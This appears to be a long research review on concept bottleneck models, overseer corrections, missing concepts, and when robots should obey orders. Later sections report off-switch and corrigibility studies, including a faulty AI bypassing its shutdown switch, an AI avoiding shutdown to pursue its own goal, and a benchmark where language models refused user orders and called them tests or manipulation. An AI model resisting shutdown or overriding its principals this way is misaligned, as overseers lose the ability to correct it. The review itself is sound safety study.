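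The method works best when the list of concepts is complete by definition. A sudoku board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, so 27 concepts are enough to determine validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that checked images of boards and passed those with low-confidence predictions to a human. With a target of 99 percent accuracy on the boards it kept, a concept bottleneck model could handle 80 percent of all boards by itself, compared with 3 percent for an ordinary network.

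The case for building concepts in is strong for a task like this, because the overseer and the model use the same concepts from the start and the overseer knows what each correction will change. For other tasks, how well the approach works depends on which concepts are on the list.

### An objection that is not on the list

Consider an invented model that looks at photographs of items in a warehouse and decides which ones need padding. Its two concepts are "glass" and "thin", each with a value from 0 to 1, and it pads an item if this score is above zero:

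score = 3 × glass + 2 × thin − 2.5

The overseer wants padding on anything fragile. All three items below are fragile.

| Item | Predicted glass | Predicted thin | Score | Her correction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | glass to 1 | 2.5 |
| Plain plaster figurine | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | none to make | −2.5 |
| Glazed plaster figurine | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | glass to 0 | −2.5 |

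With the wine glass, the intervention works. With the plain figurine, both concept values are right but the answer is wrong, so she has nothing to correct. She could get it padded by marking it as glass, but any other decision that uses that value, such as which recycling bin it goes in, would then be wrong. The glazed figurine is worse, because the model classified it as glass from its shine and so reached the right answer by accident. When she truthfully corrects the mistake, the figurine loses its padding.

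A solid wooden block has a true value of zero for both concepts, just like the plain figurine, but it needs no padding. No formula that uses only "glass" and "thin" can treat the two differently. The list is an *incomplete concept set*, meaning some uncertainty about the right answer remains even when every listed concept is known. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write this as H(Y | C) > 0, where Y is the answer, C the listed concepts and H the remaining uncertainty.

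Training can compensate for the gap. If the two parts of the warehouse model are trained jointly, the first part might learn to output 0.4 for "glass" on plaster items and 0 on wooden ones. Both values count as "not glass", so the concept predictions look accurate, but the second part can learn to treat 0.4 as a reason for padding. This is called *leakage*, where a concept's value carries information that the concept itself doesn't contain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines it as the model's version of a concept containing more information about the answer than the true concept does. If the overseer confirms that the figurine is not glass, she sets the value to exactly 0, which erases the signal that the figurine needs padding.

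### Repairs that let more through

Many designs now deliberately widen the bottleneck. This can restore accuracy without restoring control, which depends on whether corrections to the listed concepts still work and whether the overseer can correct whatever was missing from the list.

The simplest repair is a *side channel*, a set of extra units with no assigned meaning that carry information from the image to the answer. The overseer can't correct these units because she doesn't know what any of them stands for. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel might also carry information about the listed concepts. If it does, when she corrects one of those concepts, the side channel can still pass the original information to the answer.

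*Concept embeddings* replace each concept's single number with a list of numbers, 16 of them in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments. The model computes one list for "present" and another for "absent" from the image, and blends them according to its estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The overseer corrects a concept by selecting one of the two lists. Both lists carry extra information from the image. This information survives the correction, but she cannot edit it.

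Other models use *residual variables*, which are side-channel units correlated with named concepts. Correcting a named concept can therefore change these units indirectly. The overseer could set a residual variable directly if she knew what it meant.

Automatically discovered concepts are more promising in principle because software names each one. If the name matches what the model computes, the overseer can correct the concept like any other.

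### Robots with unfamiliar feet

To find out whether wider bottlenecks make up for a missing concept, researchers need to know which concept is missing. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore used computer-drawn robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. A known rule assigns each robot its type based on the shapes of certain body parts, including whether its feet are pointy or flat.

The robots' feet come in ten styles, five pointy and five flat, but the training images contained only six of them. One set of models learned the correct concepts, including "pointy or flat". Another set learned concepts that an annotator might list after looking at the training images, with a separate concept for each of the six styles. Forty percent of the test robots had one of the other four styles. For these robots, the correct label for every foot concept on the annotator's list is "no", and no concept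 on the list indicates whether their feet are pointy.

An ordinary network identified 88 percent of the robots. The bottleneck models scored as follows, before any corrections and after the largest number allowed, with true values supplied each time:

| Model | Correct list, before | Correct list, after | List without foot shape, before | List without foot shape, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
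| Concept embeddings | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

After corrections, all four models beat the ordinary network when the concept list was correct, but none did when the list left out foot shape. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck gave the right answer for 92 percent of robots with familiar feet but only 77 percent of those with unfamiliar feet.

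The other three designs pass extra information from the image to the answer, so they could in principle have recovered the foot shape, but Skirzyński and colleagues found a different failure in each.

The concept embedding model encoded the missing concept but made little use of it. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read "pointy or flat" from the embeddings 99 percent of the time. A probe trained on familiar feet and tested on unfamiliar ones was right between 30 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. The part of the model that produces the answer had also learned only from familiar feet, so it had the same trouble generalizing to unfamiliar ones. An overseer could see that the feet were pointy, but the interface gave her no way to connect what she saw to the model's encoding of it.

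The probabilistic model represents each concept as a spread of possible values, and a correction replaces that spread with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For concepts that the model's detector couldn't recognise in images, the two vectors were nearly identical. Correcting such a concept therefore gave the model almost no information and discarded the information from the image.

The energy-based model uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the answer. Learning the incomplete list made that encoding worse. When retrained without the concepts, the model was 8 points more accurate before any corrections. The diagnoses of this model and the concept embedding model each rest on four training runs, and drawings of fictional robots are much simpler than real data. Still, the benchmark shows that a model can lack, ignore or damage the same piece of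 information for different reasons.

Having a concept on the list doesn't guarantee control either. In one test, the researchers constrained the model so that knees couldn't count as evidence against a robot being a Glorp. A designer might plausibly do this because both types can have knees, but under the true rule knees do count against it. The model's weight on knees became zero, and the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

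Overseers with similar average accuracy differed in how much their corrections helped. A simulated expert and a language model each judged roughly 80 percent of the concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the gain that perfect ones would have, and the language model's only 11 percent. The language model made most of its mistakes about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, where it did no better than chance.

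### When corrections stop changing the answer

Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with the common view that designers should eliminate leakage, arguing that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. Its explanations will also be as incomplete as a leaky model's, because neither can include concepts missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga would therefore choose the leaky model for its accuracy, provided that corrections still work.

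Whether leaky models become more accurate when corrected depends on the concept list and on the training. Espinosa Zarlenga compared models on the full set of 112 bird attributes and on a reduced set of 22, made by keeping a random quarter of the attribute groups. With all 112, every leaky model became more accurate as it received corrections, though some improved only slightly. With 22, some still improved, but others barely changed or got worse, including a model with a large side channel and a concept embedding model trained without corrections.

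The large side channel contained 500 unnamed units next to the 22 named ones. Nothing in training had pushed the model to rely on the named ones, so changing them had little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is an extra training penalty, L_int, for errors the model makes when all its named concepts are set to their true values. With this penalty, changing the named units had a strong effect on the same model. Before any corrections, it identified 73.3 percent of birds, compared with 47.6 percent for a strict bottleneck. It also relied on the named concepts in much the same way as the strict model. For each species, the five units that counted most in the leaky model included an average of 4.3 of the strict model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

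The penalty can even teach concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga applied it to an ordinary network, setting 22 internal units to the true concept values during training without separately rewarding the network for predicting them. The units came to track the concepts fairly well, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeated corrections in training can therefore give a network a concept, as long as someone has already named and labelled it.

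All these tests involve correcting only the 22 listed attributes. They show that an overseer can keep control over the concepts a leaky model was given. The overseer still has no way in these tests to correct any of the 90 attributes that Espinosa Zarlenga removed, even if some of the 500 unnamed units encode it.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

Even control over the listed concepts is less secure than these results suggest, because L_int covers only the case where every concept has been corrected. A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a busy overseer will check a few. Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues study such partial corrections by measuring *intervention harm*, the average error after a set of corrections minus the average error before them.

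Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions under which leakage is *benign*. *Sufficiency* means that the unnamed part of the model retains all the information in the image about the answer that the listed concepts leave out. *Localisation* means that information about each listed concept sits in the part of the model that a correction changes. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount.

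The unnamed part stays fixed during a correction, and the second part of the model has learned to use it with the concept values the model usually predicts. A corrected value can create a combination that the second part handles badly, so fixing one error can cause another. The proof shows how badly corrections can fail, but Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because they also depend on how the second part works.

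Incomplete lists were also associated with more harm in Verghese and colleagues' experiments. Training with L_int reduced harm when every concept was corrected but did not reliably prevent it when only some were. The team therefore added a second penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Using both penalties made harm from partial corrections substantially rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

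A model that responds more to its overseer's corrections is also more vulnerable to the overseer's mistakes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models with fewer ways to bypass their concepts gain more from correct interventions and lose more from incorrect ones.

### Corrections that reach unnamed variables

A side channel normally stays as it was when a person makes a correction, even if the correction has implications for what it contains. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the correction spread. Their model gives every named concept and every unnamed residual variable a score, and for each image it estimates how the scores vary together. When a person changes one concept, each residual variable moves by

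change in residual score = (covariance ÷ variance of the concept's score) × change in the concept's score

For example, suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. A correction that raises the concept's score from −1 to 2 raises the residual's score by 1.5. If that score was −0.5, it becomes 1, and the probability that the variable is "on" rises from 38 to 73 percent.

On the 22-attribute bird data, the model identified 68.2 percent of birds before any corrections, compared with 64.8 percent for an ordinary network and 47.9 percent for a strict bottleneck. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90 percent. Marcou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the true values of those 22 concepts, and it reached 84.9 percent. Much of the strict bottleneck's shortfall therefore comes from mispredicting the concepts it has rather than from lacking others. The residual variables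 must still have supplied useful information, since the full model with corrected concepts outperformed that classifier.

In an animal classification test with only 9 of 85 attributes on the concept list, the simple classifier reached 76.2 percent accuracy when given perfect concept values, while the residual model reached 91.8 percent before any corrections.

When trained with the L_int penalty, versions with 20 and 500 residual variables both responded strongly to corrections. Without the penalty, the version with 20 still responded, but the one with 500 barely did.

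The overseer now has some influence over the unnamed part, but she cannot choose how it changes. In the warehouse, an unnamed variable might track brittleness, which would probably correlate with "glass". When she corrects the glazed figurine from glass to not glass, the model could also lower its estimate of brittleness, because most things that aren't glass are less brittle. That adjustment is usually right, but here it would make the answer worse. Marcou and colleagues' model estimates the correlations separately for each image, so it could learn to avoid the mistake, but they did not test such cases. They leave for future work what individual residual variables mean and whether they could be used to find missing concepts.

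### Concepts that software discovers

Researchers who cannot afford to label concepts by hand often let other models propose and label them. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) searches for more concepts when a user's list is insufficient. For photographs of a bird called the yellow-breasted chat, the added concepts included "tree" and "melodious song". A photograph can't show a song, so the model detected something else under that name, and an overseer who corrected "melodious song" would not know what she was changing.

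In Skirzyński and colleagues' tests with their robots, supplying the true concept values reduced the standard bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 percent when the image-and-text model CLIP had labelled the concepts. When a language model had written the list of concepts, accuracy fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent.

To see why, they replaced each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't switch any concept between present and absent, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the fine detail of their scores, just as the jointly trained warehouse model relied on a score of 0.4, and any intervention removed that detail.

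The pattern was much the same on real images. On photographs of skin lesions, correcting all seven concepts that clinicians had labelled raised accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 percent. With automatically labelled concepts, accuracy started at 69.7 percent and was lower after every number of corrections tested. On 25 bird species, the automatic version started at 84.8 percent and the human-labelled version at 39.6 percent. After full correction, the automatic version fell to 44.5 percent and the human-labelled version rose to 70.6 percent, although each bird figure comes from a single training run. On both datasets, choosing by initial accuracy would have favoured the version that became less accurate when corrected.

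Some methods bring people back into the selection of concepts. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) offers an expert a varied set of candidate concepts and, once she has chosen one, proposes others that work well with it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) has experts remove spurious or irrelevant discovered concepts before the model is retrained. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead automates the choice, adding in each round the concept that best explains where the bottleneck currently fails. It can add only concepts from a pool extracted from an existing network.

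Large language models can also have such bottlenecks. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes a model with 8 billion parameters whose internal state consists of about 33,000 concepts supervised in training, about 100,000 that the model discovered, and a residual for the rest. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, each output breaks down exactly into contributions from these parts. Users can strengthen or suppress any concept "the model has learned" (Nguyen, 2026, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*). With about 133,000 concepts, an overseer is much more likely to find the one she wants. If that concept is only in the residual, she is in the same position as the warehouse overseer.

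### Captions as a bottleneck

Free text seems to remove the list altogether. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use one model to write several descriptions of an image and a second to classify the image from those descriptions alone. Software removes class names from the text so that the first model can't pass the answer directly to the second. An overseer can add any words to the descriptions, including "fragile".

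Cagliyan and colleagues tested this on the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong in each of three datasets. Adding one phrase to the captions raised accuracy from 41.7 to 55.5 percent on birds, from 60.6 to 72.8 percent on flowers and from 62.3 to 75.2 percent on a set of everyday objects and animals.

However, the experimenters used the correct answer to choose each phrase. For each image, they took the phrase that had moved this same classifier most strongly towards the image's true class. An overseer in practice would not know the true class. The phrase also didn't have to describe the particular image. The gains therefore show that the classifier responds to words it already associates with a class, but not that it would respond sensibly to a distinction that never appeared in its training captions. If an overseer wrote "fragile", for example, the classifier may have learned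 nothing about how to use the word.

### Getting the missing concept onto the list

Wider bottlenecks restore accuracy fairly dependably, and with suitable training they preserve control over the concepts already listed. Restoring control over a missing concept requires adding it to the list. The robot benchmark measures the benefit. For robots with unfamiliar feet, a standard bottleneck with every concept corrected was right 77 percent of the time when its list included the six foot styles, and 91 percent when it included "pointy or flat" instead.

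To make that change, somebody has to realise that the shape of the feet matters, label examples and retrain the model. Labelling is the most work, since each new concept means going through the whole dataset again. Language models can reduce that work. Skirzyński and colleagues point to systems in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into a decision. Adding "Is it fragile?" to such a system takes one line and a change to the rule. This works because the language model already has the concept, as is also the case when a language model writes new features for a robot.

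A missing concept is easier to notice with a strict bottleneck. If the overseer has checked that the plain figurine is neither glass nor thin and the model still does not pad it, the fault lies in either the formula or the list of concepts. The wooden block has the same values and needs no padding, so no formula could separate the two items, and the fault must be in the list. A side channel may let the model handle both items correctly, leaving nobody a reason to look for the missing concept until the side channel fails on an unfamiliar item. *Concept frustration* (2026) concerns another possible sign of an incomplete list, a conflict between human concepts and the model's own representation.

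## The case for deferring when feedback makes no sense

Someone has to identify a missing concept before anyone can teach it to the robot or add it to a list. Until then, the robot has to respond to orders that fit none of its hypotheses. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, recommend that it err on the side of following such orders. A robot that sometimes overrules people can serve them better than one that always obeys, but only if it has the right features, and designers can rarely be sure that it does.

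### What a robot can gain by disobeying

Milli and colleagues study a game with many independent rounds. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, and the robot has to estimate the weights from the orders it has received.

The person is noisily rational, as in Bobu and colleagues' model, but here the formula divides by β instead of multiplying by it. The person therefore always orders the best action when β is near 0 and orders almost at random when β is large, the reverse of situational confidence.

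*Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. *Autonomy advantage* is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with simply obeying:

autonomy advantage = average of (reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action)

Suppose the best action is always worth 5, and the person orders it 80 percent of the time but otherwise orders one worth 1. A robot that always obeys earns 4.2 on average. A robot that knew her weights would follow 80 percent of her orders and earn 5, an autonomy advantage of 0.8.

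Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, if it acts on the mean of its posterior over the weights. It does strictly better unless the person always orders the best action. As the robot learns, its advantage approaches the largest possible, and it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. When people make more mistakes, the robot can improve more on obedience, but it also learns more slowly from them.

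### An order that no weights can explain

The proof assumes that the robot's hypothesis space contains the person's true weights. Milli and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when it doesn't, using three actions and two features. The table adds an invented third feature, which is 1 if the action keeps a cup clear of a laptop.

| Action | Two features | Reward with weights θ₁ and θ₂ | Three features | Reward with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 1 |
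|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) | (−1, −1, 0) | −0.6 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 0.6 |

With two features, C is best if the weights add up to more than zero, A is best if they add up to less, and all three actions tie if they add up to exactly zero. No weights make B strictly best, so an order to do B is *dominated*, and a robot that maximises its estimate of the person's preferences will override it however often she repeats it. With the third feature, the robot can learn weights that make B best.

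Milli and colleagues then ran simulations with ten actions per round and ten features that mattered to the person. They drew the features and weights at random and set β to 2. Robots missing some of these features were less obedient than they should have been, and their autonomy advantage could be negative, which means the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than a robot with the correct ten but still reached the maximum advantage, because the true weights remained in their hypothesis space.

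Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. Extra features help only if they include the missing concept, and each one adds a weight that the model must learn from scarce feedback.

### Obeying the first ten orders

A robot can also test whether it is missing features. In Milli and colleagues' version, it always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. If the actions match for nearly every order, the robot starts acting on its estimate from all the orders. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test raised the reward of robots with missing features, and robots that had every feature did as well as without it.

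The test relies on *maximum-likelihood estimation*, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable and ignores any prior. (Larger weights always make the order more probable, so the designer has to cap their size at a very large number.) After a single order, these weights make the ordered action best if any weights can, so if the robot would still have disobeyed, the order must have been dominated. A Bayesian robot's prior can outweigh a single order, so it might disobey an order its features could explain. Maximum-likelihood estimation also works with a wrong value of β, because the error only rescales the weights.

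However, the test detects only whether a robot has too few features, so a robot can pass it while missing a relevant concept. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so the other eight of the ten actions are dominated. Each extra feature lets more actions be best, and with nine randomly drawn features all ten can be. A robot that lacked just one of the ten features in the simulations would therefore pass every time, as would a robot with nine features unrelated to anything the person wanted.

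In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes another way a robot can pass the test. The person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot represents both as the same action and always performs the bad version. It predicts her choice perfectly, so it passes and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely, which means that it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

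Carey's robot lacks a concept it needs to carry out the order, whereas the robot in the three-action example lacks only the reason for the order. The orders in Milli and colleagues' paper name an action from a list that the person and robot share, such as "take the upper path". But a robot without the concept of fragility does not know which objects an instruction like "be gentle with the fragile ones" covers. The argument that an agent has to understand an instruction to disobey it, cited in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), also applies to obeying one.

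### Orders to shut down

Deference matters most when the order is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proved that a robot that wants to maximise a person's reward, but is uncertain what that is, has no incentive to disable its off switch if the person uses it rationally. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the result with an assistant called Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If he asks, she has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the value is 0, so asking has an expected value of 18.

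Asking becomes less valuable as Rob grows more confident. If his range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob may mishear Alice. With these numbers, if he mistakes yes for no or no for yes more than about 1.2 percent of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value. A robot with a missing concept can easily become overconfident, which would weaken its reason to defer when it most needed correcting. For example, repeated upward pushes convinced one robot that someone liked height.

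Carey shows how much harm a wrong model can do. In one game, a risky action gives the person a reward of 2 − 52θ and a safe one gives 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error gives the AI the formula 2 + 52θ. The AI then takes the risky action whatever she orders, because under its formula that action is always worth at least 2. In half of these cases, or 5 percent of the total, θ is 1 and she loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The remaining cases can add at most 1.45 to her average, so she loses on average however well she plays.

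Adding an off switch does not help if the faulty AI decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else. She then earns 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. But if the AI can bypass the switch, the faulty version does so to prevent her from using it. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a system that has no incentive to remove it.

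Like a missing concept, a sign error leaves the truth outside the AI's hypothesis space, so further learning cannot correct the mistake. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues more generally that an uncertain AI might accept shutdown because people know more about its goal than it does, but it might do better by avoiding shutdown, learning what they know, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If its hypotheses never included what people want, it then pursues the wrong goal as firmly as if programmers had fixed that goal.

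Some later designs avoid this problem by not deriving deference from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) makes deference a separate objective that takes priority over the task reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, even if the goal is not what people want. A trained model would still have to learn what counts as deferring, and some researchers doubt that it would share people's concept of being "corrigible", or open to correction.

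Obedience also does not guarantee a good outcome. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an obedient agent does no harm on average if two further conditions hold. The person must order a shutdown whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping, and the shutdown itself must not be expected to cause harm. A self-driving car that shuts down by stopping abruptly on a motorway would violate the second condition.

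Language models differ widely in how much they defer. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models orders that would reduce their payoff in a simple game. In one version, a model could take one marshmallow immediately or get two by waiting 15 turns, and the user told it to take one. In the other, taking early yielded far more than waiting, and the user told it to wait. Seven models mostly obeyed both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to take the single marshmallow but obeyed the order to wait, so a user could stop them from acting but could not make them take a bad deal. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly disobeyed both orders.

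The models had all the information needed to compare the payoffs, so the experiment did not test how models act when they lack a concept. But the user gave no reason for the orders, and Opus 4.6 often assumed a bad one. It disobeyed the order to wait in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of them it described the order as a test or an attempt at manipulation. Bühler and colleagues warn that in real situations the user may have information the model lacks.

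### Learning after handing back control

Obeying an order to avoid the laptop protects the laptop once, but the robot still lacks the concept the next time. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, show how deference can become a first step towards learning. In their set-up, a person steers a simulated robot arm from a keyboard while the robot tries to work out her goal and help. It estimates situational confidence for each goal it knows, and sets her share of control to

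share = the smaller of 1 and 1/β

where β is its confidence in the likeliest goal. If β is 1 or lower, she has full control. If β is 4, she has a quarter.

When the arm moved towards a goal the robot did not know, this rule would have left the person in full control. A rule based on the probability of the most likely known goal would soon have taken all control away from her, because that probability quickly rose to 1 even though the goal was wrong.

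Eleven people then tried two tasks the robot did not know, reaching a new location and pouring from a cup. When the robot handed back control, errors were smaller (p = 0.005) and participants needed less effort (p = 0.0005) than with a standard method that steered towards a known goal. At this stage the robot was about as useful as one that offered no help. After participants had demonstrated each task five times, the robot could assist them, and they needed significantly less effort than without help.

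The robot deferred to people while it lacked knowledge, and they supplied what it needed to learn. But it learned a cost function for each whole task, and Zurek and colleagues retested it on those same tasks, so they did not test whether it had learned a distinction it could apply to other tasks.

### The cost of obeying mistaken orders

A robot that always obeys its owner also carries out the owner's mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. Mirsky gives the example of a guide dog, which trainers teach to refuse an order to walk forward when a vehicle is approaching.

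A guide dog can justifiably disobey an unsafe command because it can recognise the danger. Mirsky's procedure for justified disobedience requires an agent to infer what the person is trying to do, predict her plan, and check that plan against standing goals such as her safety. An agent that lacks a concept she is using may get any of these steps wrong. The autonomy advantage, which is the expected gain from acting on its own judgement instead of obeying, may then be negative, in which case obeying gives up nothing.

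A robot can also give up gains by obeying unnecessarily. If its features are complete but the person makes mistakes, some of her orders may still be dominated, and the robot may fail the ten-order test. Under Milli and colleagues' rule, it then obeys permanently. Repeating the test later, especially after adding a feature, would limit the loss.

Deference has a different drawback in the reverse case, where the AI has information the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can then have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, because she may decide with less information than the AI has.

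### When nobody gives an order

A robot will only get an order if someone is watching it, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that constant supervision may be impractical. The robot could ask before acting, but *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but too annoying to be of much use.

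A more practical robot would ask only in unfamiliar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, performs nearly as well as the mentor it consults, even when some mistakes are irreversible, and needs less help over time. Asking for help is the best reply to the worry about missing orders, because the agent can request guidance before it acts.

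The guarantee depends on how the agent judges similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which takes a related approach, assumes that an action the mentor called safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Suppose a robot has learned from its mentor that it can toss plastic cups into a box. If it measures similarity only by size and shape, it will treat a glass of the same size and shape as familiar and toss it without asking. To ask in time, it needs a measure of similarity that distinguishes the glass from the cups, though it doesn't need a concept of fragility.

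*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used the video game CoinRun to test an agent that had learned the wrong goal and could ask an expert for help when it was uncertain which action to take. Asking always improved the agent's performance, even when it asked very rarely, but it tended to ask repeatedly only after it had made a mistake.

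## The case that capable models already contain human concepts

To ask for help in time, a robot needs a measure of similarity that separates a glass from a plastic cup of the same shape. Perhaps nobody has to build that measure, because a large neural network that learns to predict text, images or video has to account for glasses that shatter and cups that bounce, and it may learn to represent fragility as a result. If capable models generally acquire the concepts people use, an overseer's correction only has to indicate which of the model's existing concepts she means, rather than teach it a new one.

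### Information that travels far

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has developed the best-known theoretical argument for this view, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims: that many different minds in our physical world will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, that these are mostly the concepts humans use, and that they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance.

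The claim about distance explains the other two. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but someone across the room can track it with six numbers for its position and orientation, plus a few for the lid. Each molecule's motion affects its neighbours, but noise soon erases any trace of it further away. According to Wentworth's *telephone theorem*, if things directly affect only what is near them, the only information that survives over a long enough distance is information that passes from place to place almost perfectly. Even a signal that kept 99 percent of its strength at each step would have less than 0.005 percent left after 1,000 steps. Learners trying to predict or influence distant things therefore have the same small amount of information available, whatever they are made of.

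Wentworth also points to how quickly children learn words. There are 512 possible nine-pixel black-and-white pictures, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Each label rules out half of the remaining ways, so a learner with no other guidance needs all 512 labels. There are vastly more possible real images, yet a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Babies must favour a few ways of sorting before they hear the word, and natural abstractions would explain which ones. But babies share a brain design with the adults who teach them, so their success is weaker evidence about learners built differently.

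A system can perform well without using natural abstractions. As Wentworth says in the AXRP interview, it could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, behaving optimally while its internals looked like noise. He expects training to favour natural concepts because it tends to find solutions that still work after small changes to the network or the data. At the time of the interview, his theorems did not establish which kinds of agents would converge on these concepts.

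### A concept that another model must determine

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of the hypothesis precise. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

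Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and last 500 rolls. The die's bias is very nearly a natural latent, because either batch gives a good estimate of it and, once the bias is known, one batch doesn't help predict the other. The complete list of rolls meets the mediation condition but fails redundancy, because neither batch reveals the other's exact rolls. The answer to "Does the die favour six?" meets redundancy but fails mediation, because either batch will usually reveal it but it leaves out much of what the batches have in common.

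Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches, and each has latents that fully explain the connection between the batches. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, its value follows from Bob's latents, whatever those are. Bob's latents must capture everything the batches share, and redundancy means that Alice's latent is something they share. The converse also holds, because Bob could use either batch itself as his latent. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to follow from Bob's, whatever he uses, only if each batch determines it.

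The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same again. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority (a fair coin flip has one bit). The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

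The theorem gives an overseer a weaker guarantee than it might seem to. Natural latents do not always exist, and real people and models rarely agree on all their predictions. The theorem also puts no limit on how complicated the translation can be. For example, two video frames might show a cup standing beside a laptop. Either frame shows the distance between the two objects, so any model that fully explains what the frames share must determine that distance, and therefore whether the cup is closer than 12 centimetres and whether it is closer than 13. But the frames don't show which threshold a particular person means by "too close".

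### Correction as pointing

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that most of their disagreement comes down to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts have faithful translations into a strong AI's own terms that are not very long. If it fails, the translations are so long that instilling one in the AI would take very high precision, and in the extreme case they would not fit in the system at all.

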